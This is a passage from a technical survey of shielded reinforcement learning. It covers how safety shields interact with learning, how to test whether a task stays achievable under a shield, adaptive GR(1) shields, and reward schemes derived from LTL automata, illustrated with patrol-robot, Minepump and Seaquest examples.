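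Even when a shield replaces actions consistently, the learner can lose information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem action aliasing. The paper's shields replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, so many unsafe actions can lead to the same replacement and the same reward. The learner can't tell which of them was nearly acceptable. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. In earlier studies cited in the paper, agents trained with such a penalty often did better than agents trained with a constant penalty or none.

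Pre-shielding avoids replacing actions, but the evidence on whether it works better is mixed. In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them or projecting them onto the nearest safe action. But researchers had mostly used masking in grid worlds and games with few actions, which are closer to the finite MDPs considered here. For such problems, a mask is probably the simpler choice if the learning algorithm supports it, because the engineer doesn't have to design replacements or decide how to reward them.

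### What the learner must observe

The shield's decisions depend on its memory as well as on the environment. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open. The agent may close the valve if it has been open for five seconds, but not if it has been open for one. A learner that observes only the level and the valve's setting cannot distinguish these two situations, even though trying to close the valve has different consequences in each.

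The shield still keeps the tank safe in this case. But the learner's observations no longer form the states of an MDP, so the convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply. The learner should therefore have access to:

- the state of the environment
- the state of the shield, which consists of the state of the safety automaton and the state of the abstraction
- the mask, if it works with a pre-shield
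- the executed action, if it works with a post-shield and credits rewards to what actually happened

The states of the environment and the shield together are the states of the shielded MDP. Its actions are those that the shield allows.

The learner doesn't always need to see the shield's state. A rule such as "never crash" requires no memory of earlier steps. If the environment's current state also determines the abstraction's state, the shield's state adds no information, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the learner then needs to observe only the environment. For the tank, it is enough for the learner to see the water level, the valve's setting, and an added counter of the seconds since the valve last changed.

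The shield also needs correct observations. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the user writes a translation function that turns each observation from the training environment into a state of the abstract model. If the function misreads a water level of 94.2 litres as 93, the shield will let the agent open the valve, and after three seconds at full inflow the tank could reach 100.2 litres, above its limit of 100. For grid worlds, the library generates the model directly from the environment, so the two match and the user doesn't have to write a translation function.

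## Checking that the task can still be completed under the shield

The learner trains in the shielded MDP, which is safe but may no longer allow the robot to complete its task. Building the shield from the closure of the specification resolves conflicts inside the formula, but it doesn't detect traps that come from the environment, and the safety game leaves out the liveness part. If every route to the charger carries some risk, the shield may block them all and leave the robot parked in a corner. Training then runs without errors, but no choice of rewards can make the robot succeed. An engineer can detect this problem before training by examining the shielded MDP.

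### The test

The test has five steps:

1. Build the shielded MDP by adding the shield's memory to the state and deleting the blocked actions. The remaining actions keep their original probabilities, as in the definition in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024).
2. Pair each state with a state of an automaton for the liveness part, which reads the labels of the states the robot visits. These pairs are the states of the product MDP.
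3. Find the largest end components of the product. To do so, divide the product into parts in which every state has a path to every other, delete each action that can leave its part, and delete each state that has no actions left. Repeat this until nothing changes.
4. Keep the end components that contain an accepting state. These are the accepting end components, since an agent can stay in one forever and keep visiting all its states.
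5. Compute the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component from the starting state.

For the last step, let V(x) be the highest probability from product state x. It is 1 inside an accepting end component and 0 wherever no path leads to one. In all other states,

V(x) = max Σ P(x′ | x, a) · V(x′)

where the maximum ranges over the allowed actions a and the sum over the possible next states x′. If these equations have several solutions, the smallest one is correct.

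As Hahn and colleagues explain, the result is the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can achieve. A run ends up in some end component with probability 1, so a policy can succeed only by reaching an accepting end component and staying there. The automaton doesn't have to check the safety part of the task, because every run of the shielded MDP is safe.

### The patrol MDP

Consider a robot that must visit a goal again and again without crashing:

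| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | ledge | goal with probability 0.9, otherwise crash |
| start | detour | goal with probability 0.5, otherwise start |
| start | dock | docked |
| goal | back | start |
| crash | stay | crash |
| docked | stay | docked |

The task is G ¬crash ∧ G F goal. The safety winning region consists of start, goal and docked. The shield removes only the action "ledge", since no other action can lead to a crash.

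An automaton for G F goal needs two states. It moves to its accepting state whenever the robot enters the goal and to the other state whenever the robot enters anywhere else. The robot's position therefore determines the automaton's state, so the product has only three reachable states under the shield. Two end components remain, one containing start and goal with the actions "detour" and "back", and the other containing only the docked state. The component with the goal is accepting, and the robot starts in it, so the highest satisfaction probability is 1. The robot needs an average of two attempts at the detour per visit to the goal.

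However, the shield still allows "dock", which is safe but permanently ends the task. A positive test result means that a successful policy exists, but the rewards have to lead the learner to it.

Now suppose that building work closes the detour. Under the shield, the robot can only dock, and no accepting end component is left. Without the shield, it could still use the ledge. Whether the shield has cost anything depends on the task. The table compares the patrol with a task that requires only one visit, G ¬crash ∧ F goal:

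| Actions available at start | Best probability, one visit | Best probability, endless visits |
|---|---|---|
| ledge, detour, dock (no shield) | 1 | 1 |
| detour, dock (shield) | 1 | 1 |
| ledge, dock (no shield, detour closed) | 0.9 | 0 |
| dock (shield, detour closed) | 0 | 0 |

If the task requires a single visit, the robot can take the ledge once, go back and dock, which succeeds with probability 0.9. The shield lowers this to 0. If the task requires endless visits, the robot would have to take the ledge every time. It survives k crossings with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is about 0.35 after ten crossings and 0.00003 after a hundred. The probability of patrolling forever is therefore 0 even without the shield, so the shield does not lower it.

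In general, if the shield's model is exact, the shield never removes an accepting end component that respects the safety part. Every action in such a component keeps the agent inside it, whatever the outcome, so the agent can stay there safely forever and the shield allows all of the component's actions. But the shield can block the way to the component. For example, if the ledge led to a separate hall where the robot could patrol safely, the robot would need to cross the ledge only once, but the shield would still lower the probability of endless visits from 0.9 to 0.

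### What the engineer needs to know

The set of possible transitions alone determines whether the task can succeed at all and whether it can succeed with probability 1. To check whether it can succeed with probability 1, the engineer deletes every product state that has no path to an accepting end component, then every action that can lead to a deleted state, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, some policy succeeds with probability 1. In the shielded patrol MDP with the detour open, this procedure deletes the docked state and then the action "dock".

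An engineer can tell from the graph alone whether V lies strictly between 0 and 1, but needs the transition probabilities to calculate its exact value. Suppose the detour leads to the goal with probability 0.5, back to start with probability 0.4, and into a harmless ditch with probability 0.1, and the robot can't get out of the ditch. If the task is to visit the goal once, then under the shield V = 0.5 + 0.4V, so V = 5/6, or about 0.83. If the probability of the ditch fell to 0.05 and the probability of returning to start rose to 0.45, V would rise to about 0.91.

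Answering even the yes-or-no questions requires a more accurate model than the shield needs. The shield stays safe even if its model includes transitions that can't happen. For tasks that also require reaching a target, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves its guarantee under the stronger assumption that the model has exactly the same possible transitions as the environment. For example, if a locked gate blocks the patrol robot's detour but the model still includes the transition to the goal, the test gives a probability of 1 when the true value is 0.

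The test may also need a much larger model than the shield does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes shields for Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts. The shield's model only has to include the positions of the player and the ghosts, which gives about 10¹² states in one maze, compared with 10⁵⁰ for a model that also records which dots are left. Testing whether the player can collect every dot requires the larger model, so an engineer may have to test a smaller maze instead.

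### Two winning regions

The states that survive the deletion procedure form the full winning region, from which the agent can satisfy both parts of the task with probability 1. A shield can use this region instead of the safety winning region:

| | Safety winning region | Full winning region |
|---|---|---|
| States in the patrol MDP | start, goal, docked | start, goal |
| Blocked actions | ledge | ledge, dock |
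| Model required | every possible transition, extra ones allowed | exactly the possible transitions |

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) describes the difference with two properties. A region is deadlock-free if every state has an action that is certain to keep the robot in the region. It is productive if every state also has a path to the target using only such actions. The docked state is deadlock-free but not productive. The method also covers robots that can't observe their exact position, though the problem is then much harder to solve.

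Alshiekh and colleagues would count blocking "dock" as unnecessary interference, because docking can't lead to a safety violation. But if the robot has to complete the whole task, blocking "dock" excludes no successful policy. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (2022) applies this whole-task standard to agents that consume a limited resource, such as battery charge. Its shields prevent the agent from running out and from entering situations where it can no longer be sure of reaching the goal without running out, and they should allow everything else.

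A shield that blocks dead ends can also make learning easier. Carr and colleagues describe an environment with three branches: a safe dead end, a branch that always reaches the target, and one with a small risk of disaster. An agent that starts by choosing at random enters the good branch only a third of the time. If rewards are rare, the dead end can look attractive for a long time, and the risky branch may look better than the good one if it reaches the reward in fewer steps. The patrol robot faces the same choice between "dock", "detour" and "ledge", and a shield built from the full winning region allows only the detour.

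Such a shield still can't make the robot progress in general. If the robot could also wait at start, the shield would let it wait forever, because waiting would keep it in the full winning region. Junges and colleagues prove that an agent under their shield reaches the target with probability 1 if it is fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. They note that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they choose partly at random. This is true of a learner that keeps exploring, but a trained robot that always takes its highest-valued action may not be fair. Carr and colleagues point out that even for a fair robot, the guarantee sets no limit on the number of steps. Shields that force progress are a separate technique, suited to policies after training.

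Computing the full winning region, unlike the safety winning region, requires treating random outcomes as random rather than as an opponent's choices. Anand and colleagues define a separate region for the case where an opponent picks every outcome, and that region is empty in the patrol MDP.

If the best probability is less than 1, as in the example with the ditch, the starting state lies outside the full winning region. A shield built from that region would allow no action at the start, whereas a shield built from the safety winning region would still let the robot try. The two regions may coincide, in which case the simpler safety shield is enough. According to Anand and colleagues, robotics researchers commonly assume that a robot can reach its goals from every safe position, since most robots can reverse their path. The assumption fails for a robot that can dock but not undock.

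### Shields for GR(1) specifications

Georgescu and colleagues apply the idea of a full winning region to GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), a part of LTL. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment satisfies its assumptions, the system satisfies its guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees each consist of a starting condition, rules for single steps, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. An algorithm can find the winning region in polynomial time, while the general LTL problem takes doubly exponential time.

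The environment in this game is an opponent, but the assumptions limit its moves. For the patrol robot, the engineer could assume that the detour is clear infinitely often. A robot that keeps trying the detour will then get through, so the start and goal are in the winning region even though the model has no probabilities.

The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the run in the winning region. Georgescu and colleagues prove that, as long as the assumptions hold, the agent always has an allowed action and the recurring goals stay achievable. The shield does not make the agent achieve those goals.

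Their first experiment uses Minepump, a standard benchmark in which a pump must run when the water in a mine is high and stop when there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. The researchers trained agents in a simulation where this was true, then evaluated them in one where it was not. Compliance here means that the agent kept the pump off after methane and ran it after high water without methane:

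| Controller | Compliance in evaluation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Deep Q-learning without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Deep Q-learning with a static shield | 0% | −747 |
| Deep Q-learning with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

The static shield in the table enforces both original rules and lets the agent's action through when those rules conflict. The adaptive shield gave almost the same reward as the static one but complied fully. The fixed controller with the repaired specification also complied, but its reward was much lower because it couldn't use cheap electricity.

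An extended version of the specification requires that high water always clears eventually. The synthesis algorithm found that no controller could guarantee this, since methane might never go away. Georgescu and colleagues therefore added the assumption that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often. For an engineer, this assumption is probably the most useful product of the method, because it identifies a condition the task depends on. In their simulation, methane appears with probability 1/6 per step and disappears with probability 1/4, so these methane-free gaps recur with probability 1. In a real mine, a monitor could warn that no gap had occurred for a long time, but it could not prove that the assumption had failed, because a gap might still come.

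The second experiment uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before it runs out of oxygen. In evaluation, the submarine used oxygen twice as fast once its supply fell to 48 of 64 units. A shield built from the original specification failed in every episode. The adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every episode, with an average reward of 58.8. A shield that used the repaired specification from the start did the same, with an average reward of 75.6. The submarine also never ran out of oxygen under two learning methods that limit risk without a shield, but it earned only 20 and 22.5.

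These results are good evidence that the shields keep an agent safe when an assumption fails, but weak evidence about liveness. The Minepump success score covers only the two step-by-step rules, and the Seaquest score covers only the oxygen supply, so neither measures how often the agents achieved the recurring goals that the shield kept possible.

### Repairing a specification whose assumptions fail

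A GR(1) shield loses its guarantees when the environment breaks an assumption. The adaptive shield therefore monitors the environment and starts a repair when it detects a violation. A learning program first weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If a synthesis tool finds that the guarantees are still achievable, it computes a new shield. Otherwise, it produces a strategy the environment could use to prevent the system from meeting them, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees until the task is possible again.

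In Minepump, the repair removed the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. The two rules for the pump then conflicted, so the repaired specification required pumping only when there was no methane. This choice treats pumping in methane as the greater danger.

In Seaquest, a dive to the deepest level and back takes 46 steps. A full tank lasts 64 steps at the normal rate, but only 40 if consumption doubles once 48 units remain, which is too few for this dive. The repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the goals of repeatedly rescuing divers at the two deepest of the four levels.

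Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is achievable and no stricter than the original, but it may demand much less. The procedure tries smaller changes first, but if no stronger guarantee is achievable, it can end with one that is always true. An engineer should therefore read the repair's record of changes. If the rewards come from an automaton for the old goals, the engineer also has to update the automaton and run the test again. Otherwise, the learner would keep pursuing rescues that the new shield doesn't keep possible.

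### When the shield is too cautious

An exact shield preserves every safe accepting end component, but a shield computed from a coarse abstraction may not. Suppose the abstraction of the patrol MDP puts the ledge and the start of the detour in one cell. The detour then appears to risk a crash, so the shield blocks both. The robot can only dock, so its best probability of completing the task falls from 1 to 0.

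The engineer can detect this mistake by running the test on a more accurate model, if one is available. A policy that fulfils the whole task with probability 1 never risks a violation, so an exact shield would allow all its actions. If the best probability is 1 without the shield and lower with it, the abstraction must be the cause. If the best probability is already below 1 without the shield, as on the ledge with the detour closed, the shield may be blocking a real risk.

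If the shield blocks the task because the abstraction is too coarse, the engineer should refine the abstraction before relaxing any safety rule. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) divides a continuous environment into cells and computes upper and lower bounds on the transition probabilities between them. Smaller cells bring these bounds closer to the true probabilities, so the shield permits more policies. They also add states, so it makes sense to refine mainly where the shield blocks actions that lead to the goal.

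Coarse cells can harm liveness even if they block nothing. A robot may need several steps to cross a cell, so the abstraction includes a transition from the cell to itself. If the model lets an opponent choose the transition, the opponent can keep the robot in the cell forever. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes two remedies. One is to find a run in which the task fails, prove that one of its transitions can't really happen, and delete that transition. The other is to prove that the real system always leaves the cell in finite time, which justifies removing the loop even if the robot can stay there for several steps.

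The engineer can also keep the loop and add a progress assumption. *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (2023) uses assumptions of the form "if the robot keeps choosing this action in this region, it eventually reaches another specified region". In the paper's robot motion control example, adding these assumptions to the abstract game yields the correct strategy.

If the risk is real, the engineer has to change the task or accept some danger. Jansen and colleagues propose a shield with an adjustable threshold δ between 0 and 1. It allows an action a if

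δ · risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any available action

where the risk is the smallest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after the action. At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. If the agent stops making progress, the shield can lower δ slightly and restore it once progress resumes.

This doesn't help the patrol robot when the detour is closed. Docking has a risk of 0 and the ledge a risk of 0.1, so the condition for the ledge is δ · 0.1 ≤ 0. The shield blocks the ledge at every δ above 0 because docking has no risk, even though docking ends the task. If the robot had no dock, the ledge would be its only action, and the same shield would allow it at any δ.

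When a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous, Carr and colleagues suggest gradually switching off an over-cautious shield after training. This can work if the shield only forces the robot to take a longer route. But if the shield has removed every accepting end component, the robot has never completed the task during training, so it has no successful behaviour to build on.

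## Turning the liveness part into rewards

If the robot can still complete its task under the shield, the learner needs rewards that lead it to do so. Researchers derive these rewards from an automaton for the liveness part and choose the discounting so that the expected return comes close to the satisfaction probability. Giving one point per visit can favour frequent visits over certain success. Most later work builds on three schemes introduced between 2018 and 2020.

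### An automaton that guesses

A Büchi automaton accepts a run if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. The two-state automaton for G F goal is deterministic, but no deterministic Büchi automaton exists for F G c, which requires the robot to eventually stay in region c forever. However long the robot has been in c, it could still leave, so no finite history shows that the final stay has begun. An automaton that treated every step in c as accepting would also accept a robot that kept entering and leaving c.

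A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) avoids this problem with a guess. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines it as an automaton with two parts. The initial part has no accepting states. From there, the automaton can enter the accepting part through a guessing move, which changes its state without reading a label. It can never leave the accepting part, where every label leads to exactly one next state. For F G c, the guess is that the robot will stay in c from now on.

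Not every LDBA works in an environment that involves chance. Suppose the next step is a coin toss and the task accepts either result. An automaton that has to guess the result beforehand still accepts the right runs, because one of the two possible guesses is always correct. But an agent has to commit to one guess, so it succeeds only half the time. Hahn and colleagues therefore use a translation that produces automata for which the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best satisfaction probability in the original MDP. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) call such automata "good for MDPs" in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*.

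During training, the learner makes the guess, so each guessing move becomes an extra action in the product MDP. This action changes the automaton's state but not the environment's, and the learner then chooses an ordinary action. It can't undo a wrong guess within an episode, but it can guess differently after a restart.

A pre-shield's mask must allow every guessing move available in the automaton, and a post-shield must pass these moves on unchanged. A guess can't cause a crash, and a learner that couldn't guess would never reach an accepting state or earn a reward. The shield's memory must also not advance during a guess. If the water tank's shield counted a guess as one second, it could let the agent close the valve after two seconds instead of three. Bozkurt and colleagues' 2021 product of an environment, a safety automaton and an LDBA keeps the safety automaton's state fixed during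 a guess.

### The product for a combined task

Take the task "infinitely often b and eventually always c", or G F b ∧ F G c. An LDBA for it works as follows:

| Automaton state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | any label | waiting |
| waiting | guess | committed |
| committed or accepting | c and b | accepting |
| committed or accepting | c without b | committed |
| committed or accepting | no c | failed |
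| failed | any label | failed |

An engineer can also end the run on failure and drop the failed state. That leaves three states, as in the automaton that Bozkurt and colleagues give for this task.

Now suppose a robot can move between a hall and a lab, and between the lab and a workbench. The hall has no label, the lab has the label c, and the workbench has both c and b. If the automaton reads the label of each place the robot enters, the product MDP has these transitions:

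| Product state | Action | Next product state |
|---|---|---|
| any place, waiting | any move | new place, waiting |
| any place, waiting | guess | same place, committed |
| hall, committed | enter | lab, committed |
| lab, committed | work | workbench, accepting |
| lab, committed | leave | hall, failed |
| workbench, accepting or committed | back | lab, committed |

The only accepting end component consists of (lab, committed) and (workbench, accepting), with the actions "work" and "back". A robot that moves between the lab and the workbench forever without guessing satisfies the formula, but it never reaches this component and earns no reward. The robot doesn't have to guess at one exact moment, and can even guess in the hall if its next move takes it into the lab.

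Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) point out in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* that the program only needs to store the current automaton state and update it after each label, so it doesn't have to construct the whole product in advance.

### Why rewards from a Rabin automaton can fail

A deterministic Rabin automaton can express any LTL task. It has one or more pairs, each consisting of a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the bad transitions occur only finitely often and the good ones infinitely often. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing one pair, rewarding its good transitions and penalising its bad ones. Hahn and colleagues constructed an MDP in which this method fails whichever pair is chosen.

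The MDP is a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner. The two adjacent cells are goals, and the diagonally opposite cell is forbidden. The action "rest" keeps the robot where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The robot must eventually stay in either goal forever and never enter the forbidden cell. It can succeed with probability 1 by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

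The Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each goal. Suppose the engineer rewards the pair for the goal in the robot's row. If the robot lands in the other goal, it earns nothing by resting, so it goes again. It then returns to the start with probability 1 − p and enters the forbidden cell with probability p. Its probability of success x therefore satisfies

x = p + (1 − p)² · x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p)

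The same calculation for the other pair gives 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5, both values are 2/3, even though there is a policy that always succeeds. Larger penalties don't help, because the problem is choosing a pair before the robot has moved. With an LDBA, the learner can wait to see where the robot lands and then guess.

### A small chance of a rewarded ending

The 2018 scheme of Hahn and colleagues adds one end state to the product. Every accepting transition leads there with a small probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues as before. The learner earns a reward only in the end state, so maximising reward means maximising the probability of getting there. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the end state with probability 1, while a run with only a few probably never reaches it.

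For a policy that always takes the same action in the same product state, let S be its satisfaction probability and E its probability of reaching the end state. Hahn and colleagues prove that

S ≤ E ≤ S + (1 − ζ) · f

where f is the average number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a part of the product it never leaves. In the patrol MDP without a shield, a robot that always takes the ledge reaches the goal nine times on average before it crashes. Its satisfaction probability is 0. At ζ = 0.99, E satisfies E = 0.9 · (0.01 + 0.99E), so E is about 0.083, just below the upper bound of 0.09. A robot that always takes the detour has E = 1.

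There are only finitely many such policies, so there is a positive gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. If (1 − ζ) · f is smaller than this gap for every policy, the policy with the highest E also has the highest satisfaction probability. This is the scheme's main theorem. If some policy succeeds with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory.

The choice of ζ still matters in practice. In one experiment, Hahn and colleagues gave the learner two routes. One passed through many accepting transitions but ended in failure, and the other led to lasting success. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. At low values of ζ, the learner rated both routes equally and mixed them, which succeeded half the time. As ζ approached 1, its estimates for the two routes separated and the success probability jumped to 1. In all 21 test models, the learned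 probabilities matched the exact values computed by a model-checking program, although the largest model had only 122 states.

The scheme's main drawback is that the reward comes late. At ζ = 0.99, the patrol robot has to reach the goal 100 times on average before it earns anything. A round trip takes three steps on average, so this takes about 300 steps. In 2020, Hahn and colleagues changed the scheme to pay one point at every accepting transition, while keeping the chance of ending the run. They proved that

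E = (1 − ζ) · expected total reward

so both versions rank policies in the same order. The learner can also do without the end state by multiplying each reward by ζ for every reward it has already earned.

Neither version discounts steps between rewards, which can mislead Q-learning. Once the patrol robot has docked, its only action keeps it docked and earns nothing. The update rule then leaves the table entry for this action unchanged, so if the entry starts at 1, docking looks as good as patrolling forever. Bozkurt and colleagues raise this objection to the 2018 scheme. Starting all entries at 0 removes this error but can leave ties. If the robot could wait at the start, waiting and trying the detour would both have a value of 1, because the robot could always try the detour later. Hahn and colleagues' software therefore chooses at random among the highest-valued actions.

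### Small rewards and two discounts

The scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues discounts every step, but discounts steps outside accepting states far less. In the form they used in 2021, a single small number r sets the reward R(x) and the discount Γ(x) in each product state x:

| Product state | Reward R | Discount Γ |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | r | 1 − r |
| any other | 0 | 1 − r² |

The return of a run x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on is

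R(x₀) + Γ(x₀)R(x₁) + Γ(x₀)Γ(x₁)R(x₂) + …

and the Q-learning update becomes

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, a) + α · (R(x) + Γ(x) · max Q(x′, b))

Under a pre-shield, the maximum ranges over the allowed actions and any guessing moves.

A run that visits an accepting state at every step has a return of exactly 1. A run that visits one only k times has a return of at most 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as r shrinks. Other steps reduce the return very little, because r² is much smaller than r. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the expected return of each policy approaches its satisfaction probability as r approaches 0. For every r below some threshold, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Since both discounts are below 1, the optimal values are unique and Q-learning converges to them. For instance, the entry for staying docked shrinks towards 0 whatever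 its starting value.

For the patrol robot under the shield, let p be the probability of reaching the goal in one attempt at the detour. The goal is the only accepting state, so the values V of the patrolling policy satisfy

V(goal) = r + (1 − r) · V(start)

V(start) = (1 − r²) · [p · V(goal) + (1 − p) · V(start)]

Inserting the first equation into the second and solving gives

V(start) = 1 / (1 + r/(p(1 − r²))) ≈ 1/(1 + r/p)

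With r = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the value is about 0.98. The true satisfaction probability is 1, and the 0.02 difference comes from the steps between visits. Without the shield, a robot that always took the ledge would have a value of only about 0.08, so the detour would still score higher under this scheme. In their 2021 paper, Bozkurt and colleagues also apply each state's discount to its own reward, which lowers the patrol value to about 0.97 but doesn't change the order of the policies.

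The approximation shows what happens when visits are rare:

| Chance p per step of reaching the goal | Value at r = 0.01 | Value at r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

All these policies succeed with probability 1. Suppose the robot with p = 0.01 could also take a gamble that keeps it at the goal forever with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The gamble has a value of about 0.6, so the learner would wrongly prefer it at r = 0.01, but not at r = 0.001. A shield that blocks a fast route can lower p and so require a smaller r.

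But a smaller r makes learning harder. At r = 0.01, waiting for one step lowers a value of 0.98 by only about 0.0001, and the learner has to detect this difference despite random outcomes. In one experiment, Bozkurt and colleagues used 100,000 episodes of 100 steps for a product with only 80 states.

The 2020 scheme of Hahn and colleagues is nearly the same as this one with r = 1 − ζ, but it discounts only at accepting transitions and gives rewards of 1 instead of r. They consider it an improvement because it needs only one discount parameter. For tabular Q-learning, though, the second discount seems worth keeping because it makes the values unique and breaks ties in favour of progress. Setting it to 1 − r² leaves only r to choose.

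### Rewarding goals in rounds

Some tasks have several recurring goals, such as G F a ∧ G F b. A generalised Büchi automaton has one set of accepting states for each goal and accepts a run if it visits every set infinitely often. If each visit to any set earned a reward, the robot could stay at a and ignore b. Hasanbeig and colleagues avoid this by rewarding each set only once per round:

1. Start with a list of all the accepting sets.
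2. When the automaton enters a state in a listed set, pay a fixed positive reward and remove the set from the list.
3. When the last set leaves the list, refill the list with all the other sets.
4. Pay nothing at any other step.

A robot that stays at a now earns one reward and then nothing until it has visited b. The refilling rule needs an exception for tasks with only one accepting set. As defined, the rule would leave the list empty after the first visit, so an implementation has to put the set back.

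The learner also needs access to the list. The automaton's state doesn't always determine what is on it, although Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose a simple automaton records only the robot's current label, and the robot is in a corridor between a and b. The list contains b if the robot has visited only a, but it contains a if the robot visited a and then b. The automaton is in the same state in both cases, yet the same move earns different rewards. Adding the list to the product state fixes this.

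The paper gives two theorems for finite MDPs. One states that Q-learning finds a "satisfying" policy, meaning one with a success probability above 0, if such a policy exists. The other states that the learned policy maximises the satisfaction probability. Its proof assumes a "properly tuned" discount and treats the expected return as the satisfaction probability times a factor that is the same for every policy. But with an ordinary discount, that factor depends on how often a policy collects rewards. For the warehouse robot, which has one recurring goal, the scheme amounts to one point per visit, so at γ = 0.9 it favours rushing over creeping. Hasanbeig and colleagues also mention a discount that applies only when the learner earns a reward. It resembles the discount of Hahn and colleagues and has the same problem with ties.

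The scheme can produce a useful policy even when the full task is impossible. In that case, according to Hasanbeig and colleagues, the learner converges to a policy that visits as many different accepting sets as possible.

### Choosing the parameters and learning faster

Shao and Kwiatkowska compared all three schemes with their own in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023). In one test, an easy route passed through a row of accepting states to a dead end. The best route led through a random gate, which sometimes gave access to a permanent accepting state. Over 100 training runs, the round-based scheme failed to converge to the best policy, and Hahn's and Bozkurt's schemes converged more slowly than the new one.

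The new method extends the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. It counts the accepting states visited in an episode, up to a limit K, and increases the reward as the count grows, so the first few visits on the way to a dead end earn little. It also learns more from each step by working out what would have happened in every other automaton state and updating those table entries. This remains valid under a safety shield because the actions the shield allows do not depend on the state of the liveness automaton.

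On an eight-by-eight frozen lake with slippery ground, the versions with these extra updates converged after about 150,000 steps, while the three older schemes had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. The extra updates take computing time, but in a simulated office the full method converged in 27.5 seconds, compared with 96.8 seconds without them.

Shao and Kwiatkowska also give formulas for the largest reward U and the discount γ outside accepting states:

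U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C · N + D)

Here C is the average number of accepting states visited before a run gets stuck in failure, D is the average number of non-accepting states visited before it reaches lasting success, and N is the average number of steps between accepting states after that. In the gate test, C and D are at most about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Raising U to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 made training fail, but more cautious values did no harm.

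When these averages are unknown, the paper suggests using the number of states as an upper bound for N, and the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability for C and D. These bounds do not hold in general. The first fails in the patrol MDP, which has four states, if the detour succeeds once in a hundred attempts, because the average round trip then takes 101 steps. The second fails in a corridor of ten stages where each step succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise sends the robot back to the start. The robot needs 2,046 steps on average, while the bound gives 22. An engineer with a model of the environment should calculate the averages from it.

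Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls the earlier schemes with guarantees impractical because they need too much experience and their parameters are hard to choose. The formulas help with choosing parameters only if the engineer can estimate the averages in them.

### Tasks that finish

A task such as "collect the permit, then go to the aisle" is complete after finitely many steps, so a reward machine is enough and a Büchi automaton isn't needed. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads labels and outputs a reward at each transition. For this task, it needs three states, "no permit", "permit" and "done", and it outputs a reward of 1 on entering "done". Pairing the machine's state with the environment's state gives the learner an ordinary MDP, in which the reward depends only on the current transition.

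The discount can still distort the result. Suppose the patrol robot has no shield and only needs to reach the goal once, for a reward of 1 on arrival. The ledge has a value of 0.9, and the detour 0.5/(1 − 0.5γ). At γ = 0.8, the detour is worth 0.83, so the learner takes the ledge and fails one time in ten. At γ = 0.95, the detour is worth 0.95, so the learner takes it.

According to Shao and Kwiatkowska, reward machines are strictly less expressive than LTL, since LDBAs can also express conditions on infinite runs. The limitation lies in both the machine and how the learner adds up rewards. A machine can give a reward for each visit to the goal, but an ordinary discounted sum of these rewards does not measure whether the visits continue forever.

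### Learning without restarts

The schemes above for endless tasks normally restart the robot after each episode, but some systems, such as plant controllers, have to learn in one continuous run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning without restarts that maximises the average reward per step. The paper extends the group's 2022 conference paper with complete proofs, a wider class of MDPs and tasks that include a separate performance reward.

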